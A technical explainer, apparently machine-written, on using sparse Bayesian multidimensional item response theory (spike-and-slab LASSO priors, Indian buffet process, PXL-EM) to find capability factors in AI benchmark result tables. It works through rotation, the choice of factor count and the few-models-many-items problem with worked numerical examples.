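# Sparse multidimensional item response theory for finding capability factors in AI benchmark results

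## Item response models, factors and AI benchmark data

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) is a family of statistical models that explain test results in terms of a few hidden abilities in each test-taker. Psychologists and education researchers developed it for people taking exams and filling in questionnaires. Researchers now also apply it to AI models, with benchmark questions in place of exam questions. Sparse versions allow each question to depend on only a few of the abilities. *Sparse Bayesian Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Li, Gibbons and Ročková, 2023) also estimates the number of abilities from the data. A method like this could in principle reduce thousands of benchmark results to a short list of the capabilities in which AI models differ. Whether it works in practice depends partly on the mathematics and partly on the unusual shape of benchmark data.

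### What a benchmark score measures

Benchmark results form a response matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per item (a single question or task). In the simplest case, each cell is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, treats this table as the end product of every AI evaluation. In agent benchmarks, a row usually represents an AI model together with its scaffold, the software that handles its search, tool use and error recovery, so part of the model's apparent ability may come from the scaffold.

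Take an invented table with four AI models and four items:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Debugging | Refactoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Models B and C both score 50% but pass none of the same items. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score like this is an inference, although people present it as a direct measurement. Anyone who reads the score as capability is assuming some theory of what capability is. The usual theory, mostly unstated, is that all items are equally informative, so the average is enough.

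The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, makes that assumption exact. In it, AI model i passes item j with probability σ(θ_i − b_j), where θ_i is the AI model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that the raw total score contains all the information about ability only under this equation, at least among equations that depend on ability and difficulty through their difference. B and C therefore get the same ability under the Rasch model, which treats their opposite patterns as luck.

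The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item its own weight:

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(a_j θ_i + d_j)

The discrimination a_j sets how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. The intercept d_j sets the chance that a model with ability zero passes. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, which equals −d_j/a_j. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0.5. If one has discrimination 2, a model with ability 0 passes it 27% of the time and a model with ability 1 passes it 73% of the time. If the other has discrimination 0.5, the same two models pass it 44% and 56% of the time, so it gives little evidence about which is better. Jo and Wilson note that, as a result, two AI models with equal accuracy can end up with different abilities because they failed items of different discrimination.

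*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under the 2PL, the model with the higher θ has the higher predicted chance of success on every item, provided the discriminations are positive, as they normally are. The 2PL therefore can't predict that B will do better on algebra and C on debugging, which would require a second ability.

### Several abilities at once

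MIRT replaces the single ability by a list. In the notation of Li and colleagues,

P(Y_ij = 1) = g(B_j'θ_i + d_j)

Here θ_i contains K abilities, one for each factor. A factor is a hidden dimension along which AI models differ. B_j contains K loadings, which are the weights of those factors in item j. B_j'θ_i is the sum of each loading multiplied by the matching ability. The intercept d_j has the same role as before. The loadings of all J items form a loading matrix with J rows, one per item, and K columns, one per factor. The loadings are sparse when most entries of that matrix are exactly zero. Two factors would be enough for the invented table, with loadings (1, 0) for the mathematics items and (0, 1) for the coding items.

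The link function g converts the sum into a probability. It is usually either the logistic function or the probit link Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The two are nearly identical after rescaling. A probit slope of 1 corresponds to a logistic slope of about 1.7, and one unit above the point where the probability is 50%, the probit curve gives 84.1% and the logistic curve 84.6%. In the probit model, each attempt at an item can be thought of as having a hidden continuous quality, equal to B_j'θ_i + d_j plus normally distributed noise. The attempt passes when this quality is above zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, use this reading to show that probit MIRT is ordinary factor analysis with the outcomes reduced to pass and fail, so many tools of factor analysis also apply to it. Li and colleagues chose the probit partly because it makes it easier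 to prove which parameters the data can determine.

Because the model adds the products, it assumes that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. This may not hold for an item that needs both a mathematical insight and working code. Psychometricians have other models for items that require several skills at once.

### The rotation problem

In the invented example, factor 1 appears to be mathematics and factor 2 coding. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, each loading of 1 splits into a loading of size 0.71 on each factor, because the cosine and sine of 45 degrees are both 0.71. The abilities rotate with the axes, so a model with abilities (1, −0.5), good at mathematics and weak at coding, now has abilities (0.35, −1.06). With all intercepts at zero and the logistic link, its predicted results are as follows.

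| Item | Original loadings | Turned loadings | Chance of a pass, original axes | Chance of a pass, turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | 73% | 73% |
| Geometry | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | 73% | 73% |
| Debugging | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 38% | 38% |
| Refactoring | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 38% | 38% |

For algebra, the original sum is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 1. After the turn it is 0.71 × 0.35 + (−0.71) × (−1.06), which is again 1. In general, if R is a rotation matrix, then R times its transpose R' is the identity matrix, so B_j'θ_i = (B_j'R)(R'θ_i) for every item and every model. The usual assumption that the abilities are normally distributed with variance 1 and no correlation also still holds after the turn. The two sets of axes therefore fit any data equally well.

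The two sets of loadings nevertheless suggest different interpretations. The original axes show two separate skills, while on the rotated axes all four items load equally on factor 1, which looks like general competence, and factor 2 contrasts coding with mathematics. Both interpretations fit the responses equally well, so anyone who names the factors from the loadings alone is relying on the software's arbitrary choice of axes. The factors have no meaning until something outside the likelihood fixes the axes. A rotation has one free angle with two factors and K(K − 1)/2 with K factors, or 45 with ten.

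The sign of a factor is arbitrary in the same way, because multiplying a column of loadings and the matching abilities by −1 leaves their products unchanged. A high score on a factor can therefore mean strong coding ability in one run of the software and weak coding ability in the next. The order of the factors can also change, so anyone comparing two fits has to match up the factors and their signs first.

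When a single item's sign disagrees with the others in its column, flipping the whole column does not remove the disagreement, and the item may be broken. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an audit by Truong and colleagues (2025) of nine benchmarks, including the mathematics set GSM8K. The audit flagged items that correlated negatively with other items or with the total score. Human reviewers found that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid, with faults such as wrong answer keys and grading bugs.

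### Exploratory and confirmatory fits

In an exploratory fit, every item may load on every factor, and rotating the factors gives many equivalent solutions. The analyst takes one solution and rotates it until the loadings look as simple as possible, for example by minimising the sum of their absolute sizes. Chen and colleagues point out that the result usually has many small loadings and few exact zeros, so the analyst still has to decide which small ones to ignore. Another approach is to fix the axes by a rule, such as requiring the loading matrix to have zeros above its diagonal. This removes the freedom to rotate, but the items that happen to come first then help to define the factors. Li and colleagues use sparse priors, which favour zero loadings during the estimation itself.

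In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides beforehand which items may load on which factors and sets all other loadings to zero. Enough well-placed zeros remove the rotation problem, because rotating the factors would make some of those loadings nonzero. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) fitted both exploratory and confirmatory models to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that AI models ought to refuse. One of the confirmatory fits had a factor for direct requests (199 items), one for requests inside a longer scenario (99) and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). Each item had one loading to estimate, compared with three in a three-factor exploratory fit. However, the factors are only as good as the analyst's assignment of items to them. If direct requests to write malware and direct requests for harassment depend on different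 dispositions, a single factor for direct requests can't represent the difference.

Factors can be correlated. A confirmatory fit normally estimates the correlations between them, and Stewart and colleagues used these to check whether the named factors were distinct. If mathematics and coding correlate at 0.98, calling them two abilities adds little. An exploratory solution can also have correlated factors, but allowing them leaves even more freedom in where to place the axes.

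### General factors, bifactor models and leftover correlation

High correlations between factors lead to the idea of a general factor, on which nearly all items load in the same direction. Suppose mathematics and coding ability correlate at 0.8. We can write each as 0.89 times a shared ability plus 0.45 times an ability of its own, where the shared and specific abilities all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. This reproduces the correlation, since 0.89 squared is about 0.8. Two correlated skills are therefore the same statistical model as one general ability with two smaller specific ones, so finding that a general factor "exists" in a benchmark is a weaker result than it sounds. The data can still show how much variation is left for the specific factors after the general one is included.

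The bifactor model is built for that question. Every item loads on the general factor and on one further factor that belongs to its group, so that for an item in group s

P(Y_ij = 1) = g(B_jG θ_iG + B_js θ_is + d_j)

where G marks the general factor. All other loadings are zero, and the factors are usually uncorrelated. In human testing it is common to fit the alternatives side by side. *Practical consequences of model misfit when using rating scales*, a study of attention problems in children, did this with a one-factor, a multidimensional and a bifactor model.

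All these models assume local independence, which means that responses to different items are independent given the test-taker's abilities. The probability of a whole row of the table is then the product of the probabilities of its cells. Local independence fails when items have something in common that the factors leave out. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of several questions about one reading passage and items that share a prompt template. Analysts look for local dependence by checking whether pairs of items still correlate once the factors are taken into account. If they do, one remedy is to add a factor for those items, and analysts often arrive at the bifactor layout this way.

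Twenty questions on the same passage can produce a factor of their own that looks statistically just like a skill. Researchers have to examine the items, not just the response matrix, to decide whether the factor is a capability or a quirk of the benchmark.

### Choosing the number of factors

So far we have taken K, the number of factors, as given. One widely used method for estimating it is Horn's parallel analysis (1965). It computes the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between items, which measure how much of the variation each successive direction accounts for, in descending order. It then does the same for many random tables of the same size with no structure in them. A factor counts as real if its eigenvalue is larger than those in the same position in the random tables. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of the random values as the threshold,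 which is a common choice.

*Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) cites a large body of evidence that parallel analysis is among the most accurate of the classical methods. It was less effective on pass/fail data in a simulation by Finch, as reported in *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020). Stewart and colleagues adapted the idea by drawing random tables with the same item pass rates as the real one. The largest eigenvalue expected from pure noise also depends on the shape of the table, and is about (1 + √(J/N))² for J items and N test-takers. With 5,000 people and 40 items, that is about 1.2. With 100 AI models and 3,000 items it is about 42, so a direction has to account for as much variation as 42 items to stand out from chance.

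Information criteria take another route and compare fitted statistical models directly:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted equation gives to the observed data, k is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of observations. The preferred equation is the one with the lowest criterion value. Adding factors always raises L, so the terms in k penalize the extra parameters. In a table of 100 AI models and 3,000 items, one more factor adds roughly 3,000 loadings, which raises the AIC penalty by about 6,000.

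BIC's penalty depends on what counts as an observation. It is about 13,800 if n is the number of models (100) and about 37,800 if n is the number of responses (300,000). Papers don't always state which n they use. The AIC and BIC values in Stewart and colleagues' results are consistent with each other only if n is about 25,800, the number of individual responses in their training data.

The value of k is similarly uncertain. Most psychometricians treat abilities as random draws from a population and average over them, so k counts only the item parameters. Joint estimation treats each ability as a parameter too, so k grows with the number of test-takers. *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2020) warns that AIC and BIC may no longer be suitable in that setting and proposes a different criterion.

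Held-out likelihood avoids the counting. The analyst hides part of the table, fits the model to the rest, and checks how much probability the fitted model gives to the hidden responses. A common summary is log-loss, the average of −ln(p) over the hidden responses, where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the observed outcome. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69.

The choice of which responses to hide matters a great deal. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the single responses. The fit then uses about 80% of each AI model's other answers to predict a missing one, so this tests whether the factors can fill gaps for models already in the table. Hiding whole test-takers is a harder test of whether the loadings and the assumed spread of abilities describe models that were not used in the fit. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison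 of latent variable models*, showed that two versions of a popular Bayesian criterion correspond to these two tests, and found in two real data sets that the choice can lead to very different substantive conclusions. They recommend the whole-person version as the default in psychometrics, because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about people beyond those they tested. The same reasoning seems right for AI. Gap-filling is a fair test for someone who wants to complete a leaderboard without running every evaluation, but a claim about the structure of AI capabilities ought to hold for new models too.

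None of these methods helps an analyst choose a rotation. Parallel analysis uses the correlations between items, the other methods use predicted probabilities, and rotating the axes changes neither. An analyst can therefore have strong evidence that there are three factors without any evidence about what they are.

### Few models and many items

Human tests tend to have far more test-takers than items, which Chen and colleagues call the typical setting. For example, *Psychometric performance of the OECD Patient-Reported Indicator Surveys Patient Questionnaire (PaRIS-PQ)* analysed answers from 6,588 people to a four-item scale in a Norwegian health survey. Most AI benchmark tables have more items than models. The rows below come from Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory, from Stewart and colleagues, from *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) and from *Dimensionality and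 Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026).

| Benchmark | Rows (AI models or agents) | Items |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 153 | 1,140 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 134 | 500 |
| Global MMLU in seven languages (knowledge) | 103 | 2,800 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 93 | 4,751 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 81 | 398 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48 | 12,257 |
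| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only multiple choice | 29 | 428 |

Most of these tables are wide, with more items than rows, though Terminal-Bench has 128 rows and 89 tasks. Tables can also have missing entries. LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, is only 88.8% full because the older AI models were never tested on the newer problems. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the gaps aren't random.

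MMLU-Pro's table holds nearly 590,000 responses, but only 48 for each item, one from each model. From those 48, a fit with three factors has to estimate four numbers per item, three loadings and an intercept. Factors are inferred from how items correlate across models, and with 48 models the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.15. With 6,588 people it would be 0.012. MMLU-Pro has about 75 million pairs of items, so hundreds of thousands of them would show correlations above 0.4 in size even if all the items were unrelated.

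Adding questions doesn't make up for having few AI models. Chen and colleagues review a result for joint estimation with a fixed number of factors, which shows that the typical error in the predicted probabilities shrinks, at best, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test-takers (N) or items (J), whichever is smaller. Human tests usually have fewer items than test-takers, so a longer test helps. AI data has fewer models than items, so doubling the length of MMLU-Pro would not change that limit. Adding AI models would help, but they would have to be different from one another, because the theory assumes independent test-takers and many AI models share a base model, training data or a developer.

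## A sparse Bayesian estimator that chooses its own number of factors

After an exploratory fit, the analyst still has to decide where to put the axes and how many factors to keep. Li and colleagues make both decisions during estimation by using priors, which are probability distributions that the analyst places on the loadings before looking at the responses. The spike-and-slab LASSO prior pushes small loadings to exactly zero. The Indian buffet process prior allows any number of factors but makes each additional one less likely to matter. The PXL-EM algorithm then looks for the loadings that are most probable given the priors and the responses.

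Most of these methods come from work on continuous measurements. In *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling*, Knowles and Ghahramani (2010) put an Indian buffet process prior on the loadings of a factor model and fitted it by Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn thousands of times. In *Fast Bayesian Factor Analysis via Automatic Rotations to Sparsity*, Ročková and George (2016) added the spike-and-slab LASSO and replaced the sampler with a search for a single best solution. Grushanina (2023) notes in *A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations* that this saves computation on high-dimensional data. Li and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to pass/fail answers in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

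### Why sparsity can fix the axes

In the four-item example, the mathematics items had loadings (1, 0) and the coding items (0, 1), so the absolute loadings add up to 4. The 45-degree turn produces eight loadings of size 0.71, which add up to 5.66. Even a 5-degree turn raises the total to 4.33. If we subtract a penalty proportional to this total from the log-likelihood, the readable solution gets the best score, because the likelihood is the same at every angle and only the penalty differs.

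The penalty's use of absolute values matters because the squared loadings add up to 4 at every angle. A penalty on squares, which is what a normal prior amounts to, would leave the axes as free to rotate as before. The absolute-value penalty still leaves the signs open, because flipping the signs of a whole column doesn't change the total.

Sparsity is an assumption, though, and we can't test it with the responses. AI models might differ in one general competence and in a tilt towards either coding or mathematics. All four items would then load on both factors, but the penalty would still rotate the axes to line up with mathematics and coding.

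### The spike-and-slab LASSO

LASSO is the statisticians' name for a penalty on absolute values. In Bayesian terms it corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero:

ψ(b | λ) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|b|)

The logarithm of this density is −λ|b| plus a constant, so the rate λ is the weight of the penalty. If all loadings share a single rate, a rate high enough to remove the small loadings also shrinks the large ones. Ročková and George saw this trade-off in a simulation with five true factors. Using a single Laplace prior with a rate of 20, they found five factors, but their estimate of the covariances between variables was more than three times as far from the truth as the estimate from their own prior.

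Their prior mixes two Laplace densities:

π(B_jk | γ_jk) = (1 − γ_jk) ψ(B_jk | λ0) + γ_jk ψ(B_jk | λ1)

Here γ_jk is a hidden variable that equals 1 if item j depends on factor k and 0 if it doesn't. If γ_jk is 0, the loading comes from the spike, which has a high rate λ0, and if it is 1, the loading comes from the slab, which has a low rate λ1. With λ0 = 20 and λ1 = 0.5, the average size of a loading is 0.05 under the spike and 2 under the slab.

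Nobody observes the switches, so the algorithm uses the probability that each one is on. For a loading whose current value is b, in a column where a share c of the switches is on beforehand, this inclusion probability is

p = c ψ(b | λ1) / [c ψ(b | λ1) + (1 − c) ψ(b | λ0)]

and the penalty weight for that loading is pλ1 + (1 − p)λ0, a mixture of the two rates.

With c = 0.5 and the same rates of 20 and 0.5, a loading of 0.1 has a slab density of 0.25 × e^(−0.05) = 0.24 and a spike density of 10 × e^(−2) = 1.35. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.24/1.59, or about 0.15, and the penalty weight is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 20, or about 17. Other loadings give the following values.

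| Current loading | Inclusion probability | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 17.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |

The inclusion probability crosses one half at a loading of 0.19. With that loading on an item of medium difficulty, AI models one standard deviation above average pass 58% of the time and models one standard deviation below average pass 42% of the time. Smaller loadings receive nearly the full spike penalty, while loadings of 0.5 and above receive almost none of it.

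A small loading gets a heavy penalty, which shrinks it in the next round and makes the penalty heavier still. This feedback lets the method separate zero from nonzero loadings without a cut-off chosen by the analyst, but it can also prevent a loading that starts out too small from ever recovering.

### The Indian buffet process

The column weight c comes from the other prior, which is named after a story about a restaurant with an unlimited number of dishes. The customers stand for items and the dishes for factors. The nth customer takes each previously chosen dish with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and also tries α/n new dishes on average. Popular dishes become more popular, and new ones become rarer but always remain possible.

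The expected number of factors in use is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/J), which grows slowly with the number of items J. With α = 2, it is about 13 for 350 items and about 20 for the 12,257 items of MMLU-Pro. The prior therefore doesn't fix the number of factors, but it makes some numbers more likely than others, and for the same α it favors more factors in a longer benchmark.

Knowles and Ghahramani could work with the process in this form because they were sampling. For an optimisation algorithm it is easier to give each column an explicit weight, so Ročková and George, and later Li and colleagues, used an equivalent stick-breaking form:

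v_l ~ Beta(α, 1)

c_k = v_1 × v_2 × … × v_k

γ_jk = 1 with probability c_k

We break a stick of length 1 at a random point and keep a fraction v_1 of it, then break the kept piece and keep a fraction v_2 of that, and so on. The length left after k breaks is the weight of column k, so the weights decrease with k. Each break keeps a fraction α/(1 + α) on average, so the expected weight of column k is (α/(1 + α))^k. With α = 2, the expected weights are 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30 for the first three columns and 0.02 for the tenth. They sum to α over all columns, so each item loads on two factors on average.

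Much smaller values of α are common in practice and theory. Ročková and George recommend making α inversely proportional to the number of variables, and Li and colleagues set it to 1/J in their theorems. With 350 items, a value of 1/J gives the first column an expected weight of 0.003.

A column's weight changes how much evidence it takes to keep a loading in that column. With the same rates as before, a loading of 0.3 has an inclusion probability of 0.90 in a column with weight 0.5. In a column with weight 0.02, the probability falls to 0.15 and the penalty weight rises from about 2.5 to about 17. A weak skill that affects a few items can therefore stay in the model if its loadings are in a well-used column, but in a nearly empty column those loadings must be larger.

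A computer can't store infinitely many columns, so the analyst sets an upper bound K* and treats every column beyond it as zero. Li and colleagues deliberately set K* too high, usually to 10. As the loadings in a surplus column shrink, the column's weight falls, which increases the penalty on its remaining loadings until the whole column is zero.

The number of factors is the number of columns that still have a nonzero loading. For instance, Li and colleagues fitted ten columns to answers from 586 people with chronic mental illness to 35 questions about their quality of life. Columns 2 and 6 were entirely zero, leaving eight factors. Their theorems instead define the number of factors as the position of the last column containing a loading big enough to have an inclusion probability of at least one half. The two counts can differ because empty columns can occur in the middle, as they did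 here.

If no column comes out sparse, Li and colleagues advise raising K*, because the bound may be excluding factors. This matters more for tables with many items. With α = 2, the expected number of loadings beyond column ten under the prior is only about one for a 35-item questionnaire, but about 425 for a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro.

### The PXL-EM algorithm

If we knew every AI model's abilities, we could find the loadings by regression, and if we knew the loadings, we could work out the abilities. Since we know neither, an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two tasks. Each round of Li and colleagues' version has five steps.

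The estimator begins by drawing many possible sets of abilities for each AI model, given that model's row of responses and the current loadings. Li and colleagues use Durante's 2019 result for probit regression here. With a probit link and a normal prior, the abilities follow a unified skew-normal distribution, which is a bell curve made lopsided by the responses. In the simplest case, there is one factor and one item, with loading 1 and intercept 0. A pass then raises the ability's mean from 0 to 0.56, reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.83, and makes its distribution slightly lopsided.

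For each draw, the algorithm generates two normal vectors, one with an entry per factor and the other with an entry per item. It restricts the entries of the item vector to lie above certain thresholds, then adds weighted sums of them to the factor vector. Unlike a Gibbs sampler's draws, these are independent, so a computer can handle all AI models in parallel. However, the item vector had 350 entries in Li and colleagues' main simulation and would have 12,257 for MMLU-Pro. A large number of items probably causes more difficulty in this step than in any other.

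Ročková and George used a linear model, where the means and covariances of the abilities are enough, so they didn't need to sample. Using only those means and covariances gives the wrong answer with pass/fail data. Suppose an AI model passed an item with loading 1 and intercept 0, and its ability is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average log-probability of the pass is −1.01, but the log-probability at the average ability of 0 is −0.69. Using the average ability would overstate how well the loadings explain the response.

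Next, the algorithm recomputes every inclusion probability with the formula above. This takes little computation because the formula uses only the current loadings and column weights. The responses affect the switches only through the loadings.

The third step updates the loadings, with a separate penalised probit regression for each item. For item j it maximises

(1/M) Σ_i Σ_m log Φ((2Y_ij − 1)(B_j'θ_i^(m) + d_j)) − Σ_k λ_jk |B_jk| − λ1 |d_j|

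where θ_i^(m) is the mth of M draws for AI model i, and λ_jk is the penalty weight from the inclusion probability. The factor 2Y_ij − 1 is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so the first part is the average log-probability of the observed results. The intercept also gets a light penalty. With 100 AI models and 50 draws each, the regression has 5,000 rows and K* predictors, and standard software can solve it quickly. The items don't affect one another in this step, so it can also run in parallel. This is where exact zeros appear, since an absolute-value penalty holds a loading at zero unless the data pull it away strongly enough.

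The estimator then sets the column weights. Each weight except the last would be the average inclusion probability in its column, but the weights cannot increase from left to right. If column 2 averages 0.3 and column 3 averages 0.5, both get 0.4. In the function that Li and colleagues maximise, α appears only in a term for the last column, so it has less direct influence on the fit than its role in the prior would suggest.

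The fifth step turns the axes and gives PXL-EM (parameter-expanded-likelihood EM) its name. The statistical model assumes that abilities are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but partway through the fitting, the sampled abilities usually don't meet this assumption. The algorithm therefore computes their covariance matrix A by averaging θθ' over all AI models and draws. It then finds the lower-triangular matrix A_L with A_L A_L' = A and replaces the loading matrix B by B A_L, which moves the correlation from the abilities into the loadings.

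Suppose there are two factors and the sampled abilities correlate at 0.6. Then A_L has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An item with loadings (1, 0) keeps them, while an item with loadings (0, 1) now has (0.6, 0.8), so the rotation has made the second item less sparse. Sparsity comes from repeating the cycle. Each rotation changes the axes, the next regressions set small loadings on the new axes to zero, and the next rotation starts from those loadings. Because A_L is lower-triangular, variation that several factors share tends to move into the earlier columns, which helps bring the loadings in later columns to zero. Ročková and George point out that A_L isn't strictly a rotation, since it also stretches the axes.

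They tested how much this step matters on simulated data with 100 observations, 1,956 variables and five true factors. The data were shaped much like an AI benchmark table, although the measurements were continuous. Without the turning step, EM had not converged after 100 rounds, and its loadings looked nothing like the true ones. With it, the algorithm converged in 23 rounds and identified the nonzero loadings with only two false positives and two false negatives. Plain EM gets stuck because it estimates the loadings and abilities from each other, so both tend to keep the orientation of the starting axes, even when it is a poor one.

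Plain EM never makes its objective worse from one round to the next. PXL-EM lacks this guarantee, because turning the axes leaves the likelihood unchanged but can lower the prior probability of the loadings. In Li and colleagues' version, the random draws can also make the objective worse. Ročková and George suggest either accepting a turn only when a bound on the objective improves, or turning for the first few rounds and then continuing with plain EM. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) does the second for a related model. Near convergence, A is close to the identity matrix, so the turn hardly changes anything. Ročková and George prove that in their linear model PXL-EM and plain EM have the same fixed points, so the turn can affect which solution the algorithm reaches but doesn't create new ones.

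### Raising the spike rate step by step

The spike rate λ0 is the most important setting. If it is too low, surplus loadings stay nonzero, and if it is too high, the posterior has many separate peaks and the algorithm is likely to stop at a poor one near its starting point. For linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised predictors, a theorem in Ročková and George guarantees a single peak when the spike and slab rates are no more than 2 apart, but useful spike rates exceed the slab rate by much more than that.

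Their solution, which they call dynamic posterior exploration, is to fit the same data repeatedly with increasing spike rates, starting each fit from the previous fit's loadings. Li and colleagues adopted this method. In their main simulation, they hold the slab rate at 0.5 and raise the spike rate through 0.5, 1, 3, 6, 10, 20, 30 and 40. At the first value the spike and the slab are identical, so the fit is an ordinary LASSO with a mild penalty. The analyst stops when raising the spike rate no longer changes the solution.

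Starting each fit from the previous one can prevent extra factors. In Ročková and George's five-factor simulation, separate fits from the same random start used 20, 20, 5 and 11 factors at spike rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30. When each fit started from the previous one, they used 20, 20, 5 and 5. The extra factors in the separate fit at rate 30 came from factor splitting, in which one true factor is spread over several columns.

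The estimated number of factors therefore depends on the spike rate, and the analyst has to look for a range of rates over which it stays the same. Ročková and George show this with data on gene activity in the brains of 40 mice, with 8,932 measurements per mouse. They ran the method from ten random starts. At a spike rate of 6, the ten runs had between four and seven factors. From a rate of 12 onwards they all had one, although the number of nonzero loadings was still falling, from about 7,600 at rate 12 to about 6,950 at rate 18. The remaining factor loaded on 78% of the genes, so sparse priors don't force every column to be sparse, and the method can return something like a general factor when the data support one.

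The number of test-takers also limits how high the spike rate can usefully go. A loading at zero stays there unless moving it raises the log-likelihood faster than the penalty. For an item with no other loadings, the fastest possible gain in a probit model is about 0.64 per test-taker, which happens when exactly the stronger half pass. Li and colleagues' main simulation had 250 test-takers, so the maximum gain was about 159. A zero loading at spike rate 40, in a column with weight 0.5, has a penalty weight of about 39.5, well below that maximum. With the 48 AI models in the MMLU-Pro table, the maximum is about 31, so a loading that had reached zero could never leave it at that spike rate, however closely the item tracked the factor. Anyone applying the method to a few dozen AI models would have to choose the rates again and check that the final plateau doesn't occur only because the penalty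 prevents zero loadings from changing.

### A single best solution with uncorrelated abilities

The algorithm returns one loading matrix, one set of intercepts and one set of column weights. Together they are a posterior mode, a peak of the probability distribution over possible solutions. It may not be the highest peak, and the algorithm doesn't give standard errors for the loadings.

It also gives no probability distribution over the number of factors. If the fit has three nonzero columns, the analyst can report three factors but can't say whether three is 95% likely or only slightly more likely than two or four. Samplers can in principle estimate this distribution. Grushanina describes several in which the number of active columns changes between iterations, so the share of iterations with three active columns estimates the probability of three factors. *On Posterior Consistency of Bayesian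 Factor Models in High Dimensions* (Ma and Liu, 2020) found that turning Ročková and George's method into full Bayesian inference was "more subtle and challenging" than finding the mode.

Ročková and George provide a score for comparing solutions, which approximates the posterior probability of a given pattern of zeros. In their simulation, the score was higher for the five-factor solutions than for the 11-factor one. They describe it as a rather crude approximation. It can rank the solutions that the algorithm found, but it doesn't measure how much probability lies on other patterns of zeros.

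Once the loadings are fixed, Li and colleagues can get uncertainty ranges for each test-taker's abilities by drawing as many samples as they like from their skew-normal distribution. Drawing 500 samples for each of the 586 people in the quality-of-life data took 9.9 seconds on a laptop. The same formula would estimate a new AI model's abilities on the existing factors without refitting. But the ranges treat the loadings as known, so they are too narrow if the loadings are uncertain, as they would be with a few dozen AI models.

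The method also assumes that abilities are uncorrelated, but in benchmark data, an AI model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Suppose that mathematics and coding ability correlate at 0.8. A fit with correlated factors could describe the four items with loadings of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A fit with uncorrelated factors has to represent the correlation through the loadings, and there are several ways to do that.

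| Description with uncorrelated factors | Mathematics items | Coding items | Sum of absolute loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, plus an extra coding skill | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.80 |
| Coding, plus an extra mathematics skill | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 4.80 |
| General ability and a contrast | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, −0.32) | 5.06 |
| General ability and two specific skills | (0.89, 0.45, 0) | (0.89, 0, 0.45) | 5.37 |

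All four rows predict the same responses. The two lopsided descriptions have the fewest nonzero loadings and the lowest absolute-value penalty, which is the same for both. In this example, sparsity rules out the symmetrical solutions but doesn't determine whether the factor shared by all the items is mathematics or coding. That would depend on small differences in the data or the starting values. An analyst who saw only the solution with mathematics as the shared factor might conclude that coding requires mathematics plus something extra, but the solution with the roles reversed fits just as well.

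## What that estimator recovered, and whether its guarantees reach benchmark data

In a simulation we know the true loadings, so we can check whether an estimator finds them. Li and colleagues simulated pass/fail answers from 250 respondents to 350 items, using five true factors. They gave their algorithm ten columns, twice as many as it needed, and raised the spike rate in steps.

| Spike rate | Loading error | False discovery rate | False negative rate | Total time so far |
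|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.666 | 0 | 554 s |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.544 | 0 | 1,433 s |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0 | 2,173 s |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0 | 2,450 s |
| 40 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0 | 2,682 s |

The loading error is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true loadings, so 0.010 means a typical error of about 0.1. The false discovery rate is the share of nonzero estimates whose true value is zero, and the false negative rate is the share of truly nonzero loadings that the algorithm set to zero. By the end, the algorithm had found all the truly nonzero loadings, and fewer than one in a hundred of its nonzero estimates were false.

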